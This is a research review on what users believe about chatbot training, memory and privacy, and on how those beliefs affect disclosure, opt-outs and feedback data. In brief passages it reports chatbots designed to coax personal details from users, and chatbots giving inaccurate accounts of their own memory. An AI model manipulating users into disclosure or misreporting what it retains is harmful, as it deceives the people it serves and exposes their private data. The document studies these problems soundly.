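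Dropbox denied this. It stated beside the setting that its partners never trained their models on customers' data and deleted the data within 30 days. In a blog post that month called *The AI trust crisis*, Willison said he thought that the features were sensible and that Dropbox had explained them moderately well, but that this was not good enough for a company holding so many private files. Dropbox had promised in its published principles not to train AI on customers' data without consent. Willison had never touched the setting but found it turned on in his own account, and he could see why people wondered whether they had somehow consented.

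Much of the argument came from confusing inference with training. OpenAI has to receive a document to summarise it, but it does not have to train on it. A careful explanation of that difference might have reassured some customers. Willison suspected a deeper problem, that people did not believe OpenAI when it said it would not train on their data. He compared this to the belief that Facebook listens through phone microphones to choose ads, which has persisted despite years of denials.

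The comparison is useful but a little unfair to the people who doubt AI companies. People cannot check a company's claim that it does not train on certain data. AI companies also have an obvious use for the data, and they do train on many people's chats by default. A Dropbox customer who had read that ChatGPT conversations were used for training was applying a fact about one product to another with different terms.

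Companies' data policies also change. Users who doubted in early 2025 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies would last turned out to be right. That year, Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out training, and a court order suspended OpenAI's usual deletion of chats.

Neither case shows that a company lied about what it was doing at the time. Anthropic announced its new terms before they took effect, and OpenAI fought the order in court. The cases give users good reason to doubt that today's policy will apply next year, but they are weak evidence that a company is secretly breaking it now. Opting out today can keep future chats out of training even if the default changes later, but users who confuse a policy change with a secret breach may decide that opting out is pointless because the company will do as it likes.

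Willison was describing reactions he had seen, mostly online, so his account cannot show how common this distrust is. The surveys don't show it either. The British survey, for example, had no question about whether people would believe a company that denied training on their chats.

### Interfaces that explain themselves

Designers often propose to correct users' beliefs by having the product show how it works. Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, tested this with 16 people who already used chatbots to look things up. Each person completed four tasks, such as identifying a mushroom, with four versions of a chatbot that could search the web:

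1. The first version gave only the answer.
2. The second also listed its sources.
3. The third added the search query that the software had written from the user's message and the earlier conversation.
4. The fourth added a line saying whether the answer appeared in the source documents.

The researchers meant the sources to show that the chatbot was searching online, and the rewritten query to show that it was using the earlier conversation. People liked the sources and clicked on them, but most did not conclude that the chatbot had searched the web. Some had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer, so they were unsure what the links meant. Three people who already had a fuller understanding did conclude that it had searched. Many people also noticed the rewritten query, but they used it to continue their search elsewhere and did not take it as a sign that the chatbot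 was using the conversation.

Even participants who could describe the general process had trouble applying it. One said that the chatbot calculates the probability of the next word, but then said it had found a particular answer by looking in a database, a common belief in the Searchlight survey. Few mentioned that companies might train new models on their conversations. Beliefs about training affected trust in some cases. One man trusted Microsoft's Copilot more than ChatGPT because he thought it had learned from code on GitHub.

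The extra information changed behaviour more clearly than it changed understanding. Several people grew more critical of the answers, especially after finding an irrelevant source, and only one reported checking less carefully by the end. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale went from 5.00 with the plainest version to 4.60, 3.38 and then 4.33 with the most transparent one. These averages don't prove that transparency made people less satisfied, because there were only 16 participants and they all used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity could also have affected the ratings. Thirteen of the 14 who gave their education had a master's degree, and most described themselves as technically knowledgeable, so a less expert group might well have learned even less from the sources.

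Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Conversational Agents*, tested a spoken assistant that described its abilities during conversation. They recruited 56 people to find recipes with the assistant and analysed the results of 52. Each person used it three times. When the basic version failed to understand something, it asked the user to repeat it. The other version explained what it had understood and what the user could do instead. For instance, if someone added ingredients one at a time, it pointed out that they could name several at once.

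After each session, participants rated whether the assistant had six abilities, four of which were real. They gained a point for each correct belief, lost one for each mistaken belief, and scored zero when they said they did not know. The average scores were:

| Session | Basic assistant | Assistant that explained its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| Second | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| Third | 3.69 | 3.73 |

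The explanations made no significant difference to what people believed after any of the three sessions. Both groups learned a lot just from using the assistant. The explanations did lead people who heard them to speak in longer sentences, averaging 5.6 words instead of 4.8. With only 52 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on beliefs, but there was no sign of a large one.

These users learned from experience about abilities they could see working, but learned less about abilities the assistant lacked. One man asked it to read a recipe aloud and got no result, but he was not sure whether it lacked the ability or had misunderstood him, as it had at other times. Another participant assumed it could filter recipes by season because the researchers had asked about it. Similarly, someone who corrects a chatbot and gets the old answer in a new chat could blame the wording of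 the question.

### A tool for inspecting memory

Memory should be easier to explain than training, because the product can show people what it has saved. In *Ghost of the past* (2024), Zhang, Ye and colleagues first interviewed 40 people at a Chinese university, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Only five understood how long-term memory worked. Some thought memory covered a single conversation, and some thought other users could share it. ChatGPT notified users when it saved a memory, but 30 of the 40 were unaware of this, and 35 had never opened the page for managing memories. Of the five who had, three deleted everything and two kept everything.

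The researchers then built MemoAnalyzer, a browser add-on that uses a language model to infer personal information from a user's past messages and saved memories. For example, it might combine separate remarks about working hours and a difficult manager to infer that the user is planning to change jobs. Each inference appears in a coloured box, which is redder for more sensitive information and more solid when the model's confidence is higher. Users can click on a box to see the words behind the inference and edit or delete them.

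In a five-day test, 36 people used MemoAnalyzer and two alternatives, one that imitated ChatGPT's ordinary memory and one with no automatic memory. Afterwards, GPT-4o could infer 22.3% fewer private details from what they had left in MemoAnalyzer than from what they had left in the imitation of ChatGPT. The difference between MemoAnalyzer and the version without automatic memory was only 4.6%. People spent about 30 seconds managing their privacy with MemoAnalyzer, compared with 24 seconds on the ordinary memory page.

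MemoAnalyzer clearly changed what people did, and 24 of the 36 said that they understood private information better after the five days. But Zhang, Ye and colleagues did not test whether people understood memory any better. Someone could delete every red box and still think that memory was shared with other users. Nineteen people also said they had come to trust the tool more. That trust may be deserved, but it is trust in the add-on, and the test did not measure whether trust in the chatbot company changed.

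The researchers also make a stronger claim for the tool than its design supports. They write that editing or deleting data effectively removes the risk from future training. This may be true for text the company has not yet copied, but not for text already in a dataset or a trained model.

The interviews provide the best sign that explanation can change beliefs. None of the 40 participants had thought about a chatbot combining several messages to infer something private, but they could follow the idea once an interviewer explained it. Spoken explanations don't always work, however. Two people in the 2023 ChatGPT interviews still found memorisation hard to imagine even after an explanation. Neither project tested what people remembered weeks later.

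### Asking the chatbot how it works

Many users will ask the chatbot whether it learns or remembers, but its answer is unreliable. A model cannot inspect its company's servers, and much of what it writes about chatbots comes from training text about earlier products. If most descriptions of ChatGPT in that text predate the memory feature, the model may answer that it has no memory just after the product has used it. Its answer can also match what the user seems to expect, as in the programming chats where a chatbot replied as if it remembered a conversation it had no record of.

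Companies can improve these answers through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps. In the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic instructed Claude to tell dissatisfied users that it could not retain or learn from the current conversation, but that they could press the thumbs-down button to send feedback to Anthropic. The May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4 had a very similar instruction.

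That is a good moment for an explanation, because someone complaining about a bad answer may well believe they are teaching the chatbot. The explanation also separates the model, which will not learn from the complaint, from the company, which may. But it leaves out that pressing the thumbs-down button sends the whole conversation to Anthropic and allows the company to train on it. Once Claude had a memory feature, the statement that it could not retain anything was also no longer true for every user. The November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 kept the advice about the thumbs-down button but dropped the statement about retaining and learning.

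xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. When memory was on, the prompt told Grok that it had access to earlier conversations and should explain how users could remove one from memory. It also told Grok never to confirm that it had forgotten or changed a memory itself. Without that instruction, a user who asked Grok to forget something could easily have received a polite assurance while the memory stayed where it was.

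## Whether these beliefs change what people disclose

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and bereavements. One man told Zhang and colleagues that he had mentioned to ChatGPT how much he missed his late brother. It asked him to say more, and he ended up sharing many of his memories.

People may be this open because they don't realize that the company keeps their chats and may train on them, and would type less if they knew. Or they may understand this well enough and accept some loss of privacy in exchange for a useful answer. Explaining the facts should make people more careful if the first explanation is right, but change little if the second is.

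### Telling users about memorisation

Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether these beliefs change what people disclose. They explained memorisation to the 16 of their 19 interviewees who had not already raised the subject. Four of the 16 were surprised and grew more worried about sharing personal data, especially about their emotions, their work and identifiers such as social security numbers. Three of those four said they might change what they share.

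Most of the others stayed unconcerned. Nine people explained why, some with more than one reason:

- Eight said that they had not shared anything sensitive, or that the model would not connect it with them.
- Three found the risk too abstract. Two of them thought of their messages only as a sign of quality, and the third had never seen such a leak in the news.
- Two thought that a leak would reveal little. One had given ChatGPT a false weight, and the other thought strangers could not tell real details from invented ones.

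The lists of participants also make it possible to compare these reactions with what people believed about training:

| What the person thought their input was | Raised memorisation themselves | Became more worried when told | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of quality (8 people) | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Training data (10 people) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| No clear view (1 person) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

People who thought of their words as training data were more likely to take memorisation seriously. This fits the idea that misunderstanding makes people less careful, though with so few people it could be chance. But the explanation worried only one of the eight people who thought of their input as a sign of quality. Either a few minutes of explanation was not enough to change what they believed, or most of them did not mind the risk.

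Understanding the risk did not guarantee caution either. One man with technical training brought up memorisation unprompted, describing it as a new way to attack people's privacy, but he willingly gave ChatGPT his unpublished paper to revise. That may have been reasonable, since sharing a single version carried little risk. The interviews also recorded only what people said they would do, not what they typed afterwards.

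### The price of a useful answer

Eight of the 19 participants said that getting the task done mattered more to them than avoiding the risk. One called this trade-off "a fair game", which gave the paper its title. A woman who wanted help with her résumé reasoned that ChatGPT could not improve it without seeing her work history. Two people said "you can't have it both ways".

Nine people were more resigned, saying their data was already available on social media, in government databases or elsewhere. One said she took the same risk by using Instagram. Sharing data for this reason is a weaker form of consent than trading it for a benefit, because someone who thinks their privacy is already gone has little reason to weigh what they get in return.

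Most of the 19 participants had not heard of the training opt-out, so even those who accepted the tradeoff often didn't know that part of it was optional. When they learned of the opt-out, many wanted to use it, including some who were not worried about anything they had shared. Four people also trusted OpenAI more because they thought it would not sell their data or use it for marketing. ChatGPT now shows ads on its cheaper plans, so those four might judge the tradeoff differently today.

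However, 15 of the 19 people removed or changed details at least some of the time. One asked for career advice but named a different college from the same university system. Two took personal information out of emails before asking ChatGPT to revise them, and put it back afterwards.

Both explanations can apply to the same person. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey of 846 adults in China about sharing mental health information with a chatbot. Many disclosed personal information despite being very concerned about privacy. They did so partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential.

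### What users consider acceptable

American users seem to doubt that their chatbot conversations will stay private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 people who used ChatGPT at least monthly. On a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), their average rating was 40 for the statement that their chats would stay private and 64 for the statement that they had privacy concerns about them. Of the respondents, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

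Although 82% considered chats sensitive, 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% had discussed their finances and 27% had used it for mental health support. At least 29% must both consider chats sensitive and have asked about health, since 82% and 47% add up to 129%. They may not have ignored their own concerns, because "wellness advice" could mean a question about stretching, and someone can consider a conversation sensitive and still think it worth having.

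The respondents were fairly willing to give a chatbot access to their chat history in return for more personal answers (a rating of 63 out of 100), but not to their search history (35), their devices (21) or their email (17). Offering a subscription worth $200 a month instead barely changed the ratings. The differences between types of data suggest that respondents had not given up on privacy altogether.

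Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment based on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits its setting. The theory describes each transfer by the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient and the terms of the transfer. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about a symptom expects the doctor to write it down. If the doctor told the patient's employer, the recipient and purpose would be wrong, even though the information was the same.

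To find out which of these features matter for chats, Tran and colleagues wrote short scenarios in which someone obtained the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. They randomly varied seven things: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the subject of the chats, whether the user knew or consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether identifying details had been removed. For example, an insurance company might receive chats about health to train future AI models. Each respondent rated 30 scenarios on how appropriate each one was and how much it would worry them, giving 9,000 ratings on each scale.

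The statistical model started from a scenario with every safeguard in place, in which an American hospital used all of someone's chats to improve people's experience of AI. This scored 41.4 for appropriateness and 62.4 for concern. Taking away each safeguard changed the ratings as follows:

| Missing safeguard | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| The user knew about the collection, but nobody asked for consent | −0.4 | +0.2 |
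| The user did not know about the collection | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| The chats were not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 |
| Identifying details remained | −2.0 | +2.3 |

The changes in the first row were too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect of anonymity on concern narrowly missed significance. Tran and colleagues conclude that informed consent matters, but their figures suggest that people objected to not knowing about the collection. Asking for permission made no detectable difference beyond telling them.

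Even with every safeguard, the average acceptability of sharing stayed below the neutral point of 50, and without any of them it fell only to about 34. The recipient, purpose and subject had no detectable effect, so people did not judge AI training more harshly than advertising or research. This is surprising because, under contextual integrity, one would expect people to rate sharing with a hospital differently from sharing with an insurance company. Some respondents may have stopped noticing the details after reading many similar paragraphs, which would make every effect look smaller. The scenarios involved passing chats to an outside organisation, so they do not show how people feel about OpenAI training on its own users' conversations.

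### Worries that follow the news

People's concerns also change over time, often in response to news. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analysed about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, Reddit's largest chatbot forum, from December 2022 to July 2024. Software identified 30,240 posts about security or privacy, or 1.2% of the total. Of these, 43.7% were about what data the companies collect and 22.5% were about how they use it, including for training.

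Ali and colleagues compared the number of posts on each concern before and after 38 events, using a model of this form:

$$y_t=a+b\,t+c\,D_t+d\,(t\times D_t)$$

Here y is the number of posts on day t, and D is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The term c measures any sudden jump, and d measures whether the trend became steeper or flatter afterwards.

Posts about sharing data with other companies peaked after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. When ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats in March 2023, more people wrote about the platform's security, and some thought someone had hacked their accounts. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT later that month led to a peak in posts about European privacy law, and the Samsung story in April led to a peak in posts about company secrets.

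Several of these events happened within weeks of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March 2023, which probably brought many new people to the forum. Since the model counts posts and not their share of all posts, extra traffic could look like extra worry. The method also can't show whether anyone typed less into ChatGPT as a result.

The posts show that people who understand the risks can respond to them in very different ways. Ali and colleagues describe cautious users who remove personal details or run a model on their own computer, and inquisitive ones who ask how the company uses their data. Some users have resigned themselves to the risk, and others dismiss it. One wrote, "I'd give them all my data to improve the bot if I could!" Explaining how training works is unlikely to make that user share less.

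### The opt-out, then and now

Whether people who object to training opt out depends a lot on how the opt-out is designed. In August 2023, ChatGPT's settings had a single switch for chat history and training, so anyone who refused training also lost their saved chats. When Zhang and colleagues asked their interviewees to find a way to opt out, all but one found this switch. Four did not want to use it because they wanted to keep their history, and a fifth hesitated. One said she was "a little annoyed" at having to provide her data in exchange.

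OpenAI also had a form that stopped training without affecting the history, but the link was inside a help article and none of the interviewees found it. Zhang and colleagues call both arrangements dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people towards a choice that suits the company. Six interviewees expected to be able to opt out of training for individual conversations, much like private browsing.

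OpenAI has since separated the history and training settings, and a temporary chat now works much as those six people expected. The training setting is now called "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic's equivalent is "Improve Claude for everyone", according to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*. Both names describe a benefit to other people without mentioning that the company will train on the user's conversations.

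Some Reddit users still distrusted the training switch, suspecting that broken scrolling or a missing voice feature was a punishment for opting out. Ali and colleagues found no difference in features between accounts with training on and off. The suspicion is understandable, though, because under the old design one subscriber had complained of having to keep chat history on to use ChatGPT's data analysis tool.

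Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students use an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. The researchers did not mention privacy beforehand. In the first session, the training setting was in the usual menu, and nobody looked for it. Eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second session, a panel highlighted personal details before the students sent a message and included a shortcut to the training setting. Four students then opted out of training.

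One student's first reaction to the shortcut was "I would opt out of this", but she changed her mind after reading ChatGPT's description of the setting. Another student opted out, turned memory off and then stopped removing personal details, because they thought the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. Opting out can lead someone to share more. The second student was probably right that the company would not train on their chats, but opting out does not stop it from storing the personal details in them.

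*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that people were much less willing to have emotional conversations with a chatbot that offered a training opt-out than with one that let them delete their data. The odds of a more willing answer were about 0.31 times as high with the opt-out. Many participants were confused about how training works. Unlike a delete button, the opt-out may also have alerted some of them that companies train on chats. The comparison doesn't show that people would prefer having no privacy control to having an opt-out.

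Of the participants who saw the training opt-out, 14% said they had used such an opt-out in earlier emotional conversations. That seems to be the closest available figure for how many people opt out. None of the major chatbot companies appears to have published its opt-out rate.

### Experiments on what people type

Researchers could test this directly by telling some people that a chatbot trains on their messages, telling others that it does not, and comparing what they type. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiment varied what a chatbot said about its memory.

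In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans chat with a bot on two days, once about loneliness and once about their hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would remember and get to know them. People talking about loneliness rated their comfort at 5.98 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.54 with the companion. The difference came from those who discussed loneliness on the first day, and was not significant among those who had discussed hobbies first.

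People also wrote more about loneliness to the stranger, averaging 86 words compared with 73 to the companion, but a gap that size could easily be chance. Cox and colleagues did not read the messages, so they don't know whether the longer ones were more revealing. The two chatbots also differed in more than memory, since a companion and a stranger suggest different relationships. Still, the result makes it plausible that people find it easier to confide in a chatbot they think forgets. Anyone in the study who believed their messages weren't kept would have been wrong, because the researchers logged every message to both chatbots.

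Other experiments suggest that how a chatbot behaves in conversation strongly affects disclosure, whatever people believe about training. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details. These chatbots significantly increased how much people revealed, and awareness of the risks did not reliably lead people to hold back.

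*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) measured disclosure directly, in chatbot interviews with 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some participants could edit their answers freely at the end, some received suggestions from software that highlighted identifying details, and the rest could not edit. The suggestions significantly reduced the personal information in the answers without making them less relevant or clear. People who edited freely sometimes revealed more, because they added details while improving their answers. Despite these differences, the three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy.

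### What oversharing and withholding cost

Whether a false belief does any harm depends on what someone is about to type. Suppose that a detail improves the answer by an amount worth B, that it would do harm H if it got out, and that the chance of this is p. Sharing it makes sense when

$$B > p\,H$$

A person's beliefs affect their estimate of p. With invented figures and a true chance of one in 1,000, two people with opposite misconceptions would choose as follows:

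| What they might share | Benefit | Harm if it gets out | Expected cost | Someone who thinks the chance is zero | Someone who thinks it is one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A work history, for help with a résumé | $20 | $1,000 | $1 | Shares it, and is right to | Withholds it, and loses help worth $19 more than the risk |
| A trade secret, for help with a memo | $20 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Shares it, which is a mistake | Withholds it, and is right to |

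Someone who wrongly thinks the company keeps nothing can therefore still make the right choice about whether to share a résumé, and learning the truth would not change that choice. Correcting the belief matters most for people with something valuable to lose. This may partly explain why most of the 16 people who heard about memorisation stayed calm, if they were right that they had typed nothing sensitive.

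Weighing the personal benefits and risks of disclosure leaves out harm to other people. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees uploaded research data containing participants' full names and personal experiences, though she disliked the idea of anyone doing the same with her data. Her participants bore the risk of an upload that benefited her. Four other interviewees took more care with other people's information than with their own.

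Withholding information has drawbacks too, although they are easier to miss. One man wanted financial advice from ChatGPT but was not comfortable giving his family's income or mentioning his children. He asked a general question, got a less helpful answer and gave up. The man who feared for his unpublished paper had ChatGPT proofread it a sentence or two at a time, in case it remembered the whole paper. This may reduce the risk of memorisation, but it also prevents the chatbot from checking whether the argument is coherent.

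Withholding details matters more in medicine, because a chatbot that doesn't know someone's age, symptoms or medicines is more likely to give advice that doesn't suit them. Some participants in *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* had not asked chatbots about cancer or their health because they did not expect privacy. One feared that the information would reach insurers and affect their care. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), women who asked about sexual and reproductive health worried about training, among other things, and left out personal and medical details. Their caution may be justified, since a court can demand stored chats.

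Some precautions make answers worse without giving much protection. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* describes people who asked generic questions or avoided writing in the first person, and warns that this may not work if the system infers personal details anyway. Removing a name or account number often affects the answer much less. One student in the experiment with the privacy panel took the personal details out of a housing contract before asking about utilities, and found that the answer was just as good.

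## Whether these beliefs damage the feedback that labs collect

Companies that train chatbots on users' feedback depend on people who may misunderstand what their feedback does. Someone who thinks ratings have no effect may never give one, and someone who thinks the chatbot learns immediately may type a correction and see no need to rate the reply. Either way, the company gets fewer ratings. A company with hundreds of millions of users can lose some ratings without much harm, as long as the people who still rate are similar to those who don't. The damage is greater if a belief changes which replies people rate or what they mean by a rating.

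### How often people rate

The major labs don't appear to have published how often users rate replies. The best figures come from research chatbots that Meta opened to the public. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users of the larger of two versions liked 4.0% of its messages and disliked about 3%, mostly for being off topic or making no sense. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a thumbs up on 2.6% of messages and a thumbs down on 2.2%. Only 31% of users ever rated anything. These people were trying out an experimental system, so they may well have rated more often than people who use ChatGPT to finish an email.

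People at work seem to rate replies rarely too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, whose users sent about 97 messages each. They clicked thumbs up or down on a reply far less often than they expressed some feeling about it in their next message.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and got a very different result. Of the 400 who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. But the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback, and they relied on what people remembered. Someone who rated only one reply in a long session would also count as having used the buttons that time. The survey is more useful for comparing respondents. Daily users were more likely to have used the buttons, while age,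 gender and training in AI made no significant difference. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to add a written comment.

Better evidence exists, but nobody has published an analysis of it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026, donated by 300 people who requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law. OpenAI's export includes a list of the replies that the user rated, and participants could donate this list for an extra dollar. The paper covers what people talked about and disclosed, but reports no rating rate. Dividing the number of rated replies by the number of all replies would give one, at least for heavy users, since every donor had at least 100 conversations.

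### How a belief can skew the ratings

Ratings can give a misleading picture even when everyone who rates is honest. Suppose that 90% of replies satisfy the user, that satisfied users rate 0.5% of the time, and that dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time. These numbers are invented. The share of negative ratings is then

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.03}{0.10\times 0.03+0.90\times 0.005}=\frac{0.0030}{0.0075}=0.40$$

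So 40% of the ratings are negative even though only 10% of the replies disappointed anyone. Meta's chatbot had a similar gap. About 46% of its ratings were thumbs down, but paid reviewers judged 82.5% of a sample of its unrated replies to be good.

False beliefs could change these numbers in different ways. For every 100,000 replies, the example gives:

| What changes | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share negative |
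|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 450 | 300 | 40% |
| Half of all raters decide that ratings are useless | 225 | 150 | 40% |
| Two-thirds of dissatisfied raters correct the chatbot in the chat instead | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| The company releases a better model, which satisfies 92% | 460 | 240 | 34% |

In the second row, the company loses half its data but would draw the same conclusion from the rest. In the third, the model is no better than before, yet its ratings improve more than in the fourth row, where the model is better. A company comparing ratings before and after such a change in users' habits could easily attribute the difference to the wrong cause.

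The skew matters less than it might seem for training. If q is the chance that a reply satisfies the user, then among rated replies

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{thumbs up})}{P(\text{thumbs down})}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{0.03}{0.005}$$

The last term is about 1.79 for every reply. A reward model that learned from these ratings would score every reply too low by the same amount but still rank them correctly. The ranking could be wrong if the term differs between topics. For example, if programmers press thumbs down while people with personal problems argue with the chatbot instead, the reward model could wrongly learn that the chatbot handles personal problems better. No published study appears to have measured whether users' beliefs about learning differ between topics in this way.

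### Why people do not rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 78 people in their survey who had given no feedback for the reason:

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so felt no need | 17 |
| Unsure how to do it | 7 |
| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but did not think feedback would lead to improvements | 1 |

Only one person out of 78 clearly didn't rate because they thought ratings were useless. The true number may be higher, because only people who were also dissatisfied could give that answer, and some of those who lacked interest may have expected nothing to happen. Still, not knowing about the buttons was a much more common reason than having a false belief about them.

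People who do give feedback get little sign that it works. Of the 152 who had written comments, 17 had heard back from OpenAI, and almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reason for writing. This doesn't seem to have discouraged many of them, since 79% of the whole sample expected to give feedback in future. The commenters' most common reason for writing was to contribute to the development of AI. They had some grounds for thinking they could, because OpenAI used false statements that users had reported through ChatGPT's feedback buttons, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less prone to invent facts than GPT-3.5.

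Some users also don't realise that they can tell a chatbot what is wrong with its answer. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about the feedback they type during a conversation. The five who had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks all tended to give up when an answer was poor. One said, "I didn't know it was possible", and another said that ChatGPT had never asked for feedback.

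A user could also avoid odd questions for fear of spoiling the model. The nearest example is a man who told Zhang and colleagues that he often tested ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things". He thought that training on these conversations would "make the AI go insane" and wanted a way to exclude them, but he kept testing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more openness about training could improve data quality, since many of their participants were happy to contribute, but they did not test this.

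### Why people correct the chatbot in the chat

People often correct chatbots, but this is weak evidence that they believe the model learns as they talk. A correction changes later replies in the same thread, so even someone who knows that the weights stay fixed has a reason to type one. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found about 15 negative reactions for every positive one in a large collection of chats. They explain the difference by self-interest, since a correction, unlike a thank-you, can get the user a better answer.

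The people Sharma and colleagues interviewed also described their corrections as a way to finish the task. They usually began by repeating or rephrasing the request, which one man attributed to "sheer laziness". If that failed, they started a new chat, tried another company's chatbot or did the work themselves. They mostly wrote as little as they could, whereas someone who thought they were training the model would have a reason to explain the mistake carefully.

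Some people challenge a chatbot about its errors as if it might change its behaviour. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied 24 conversations in which users pursued an error over several messages. The title comes from a user who had asked for a laptop manufacturer's support page and kept getting wrong links. ChatGPT apologised and said it would do its best with any future problems. Such a reply could lead someone to think the complaint had taught it something. Nothing the user wrote shows that belief, though, and people also get angry at machines that can't learn, such as printers.

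Other users in Erdal's collection tested the chatbot by asking questions they already knew the answer to. In a log, these questions look the same as sincere ones. If the user then moves on without comment, a company might take the silence for satisfaction when the user has lost confidence in the chatbot.

### How a typed correction becomes training data

A person who types a correction in the mistaken belief that it teaches the model immediately may still help to teach a later one. Take the correction about the library that now closes at 2 p.m. If the user's settings allow training, the company can use it as follows:

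1. Software searches the saved chats for messages that react to the previous reply.
2. It sorts them into types. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used five: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and how to fix it, pointing out an error without details, asking for clarification, and praise.
3. The company marks the old reply as a bad example, or has a model write a better one using the correction.
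4. A later training run uses the result.

The company would have learned from a thumbs down only that something was wrong with the reply. The correction also contains the new closing time, but someone would have to check it, because users make mistakes too. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback because the user hasn't filled in a rating.

The idea of training a model on users' reactions predates ChatGPT. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) notes that users tend to say what went wrong instead of clicking a button, and proposes ways to turn their complaints into examples of good replies. More recently, Cursor has taken a similar approach by retraining on programmers' responses.

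Estimates of how much feedback people type vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found feedback in 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 English conversations with more than one user message and found feedback in 77, or about a third. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and classed 17% as negative and 82% as neutral, which leaves about 1% for praise. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counted 30 of the second messages in 34 WildChat conversations as feedback. Its definition includes rephrased requests and requests for missing information, many of which *WildReward* would probably class as neutral.

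Software has trouble with the same distinction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to find feedback in their hand-labelled chats. It flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. In one mistake, a user who had been asking how the chatbot worked then asked whether they could build it on their own computer, and the model misclassified this new question as a sign that the last answer was incomplete.

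### Whether training on it works

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,000 replies that had apparently pleased users. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the originals had never been trained on conversation, so almost any good chats might have helped. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats instead, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% when they used chats that users had praised. Most of the gain therefore came from training on any chats, rather than from users' approval.

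Liu and colleagues tried to learn from complaints. They took requests whose first answers had drawn negative feedback and had a stronger model write new answers, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view. They then trained smaller models on the new answers. These are the scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, with requests from WildChat:

| What the model trained on | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Long, complex requests (WildBench) |
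|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers to the same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on complex ones, where the model did worse than it had before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex requests were already clear, and that a model trained to guess what users have left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely. Some of the gains in the table also come from the stronger model that wrote the new answers.

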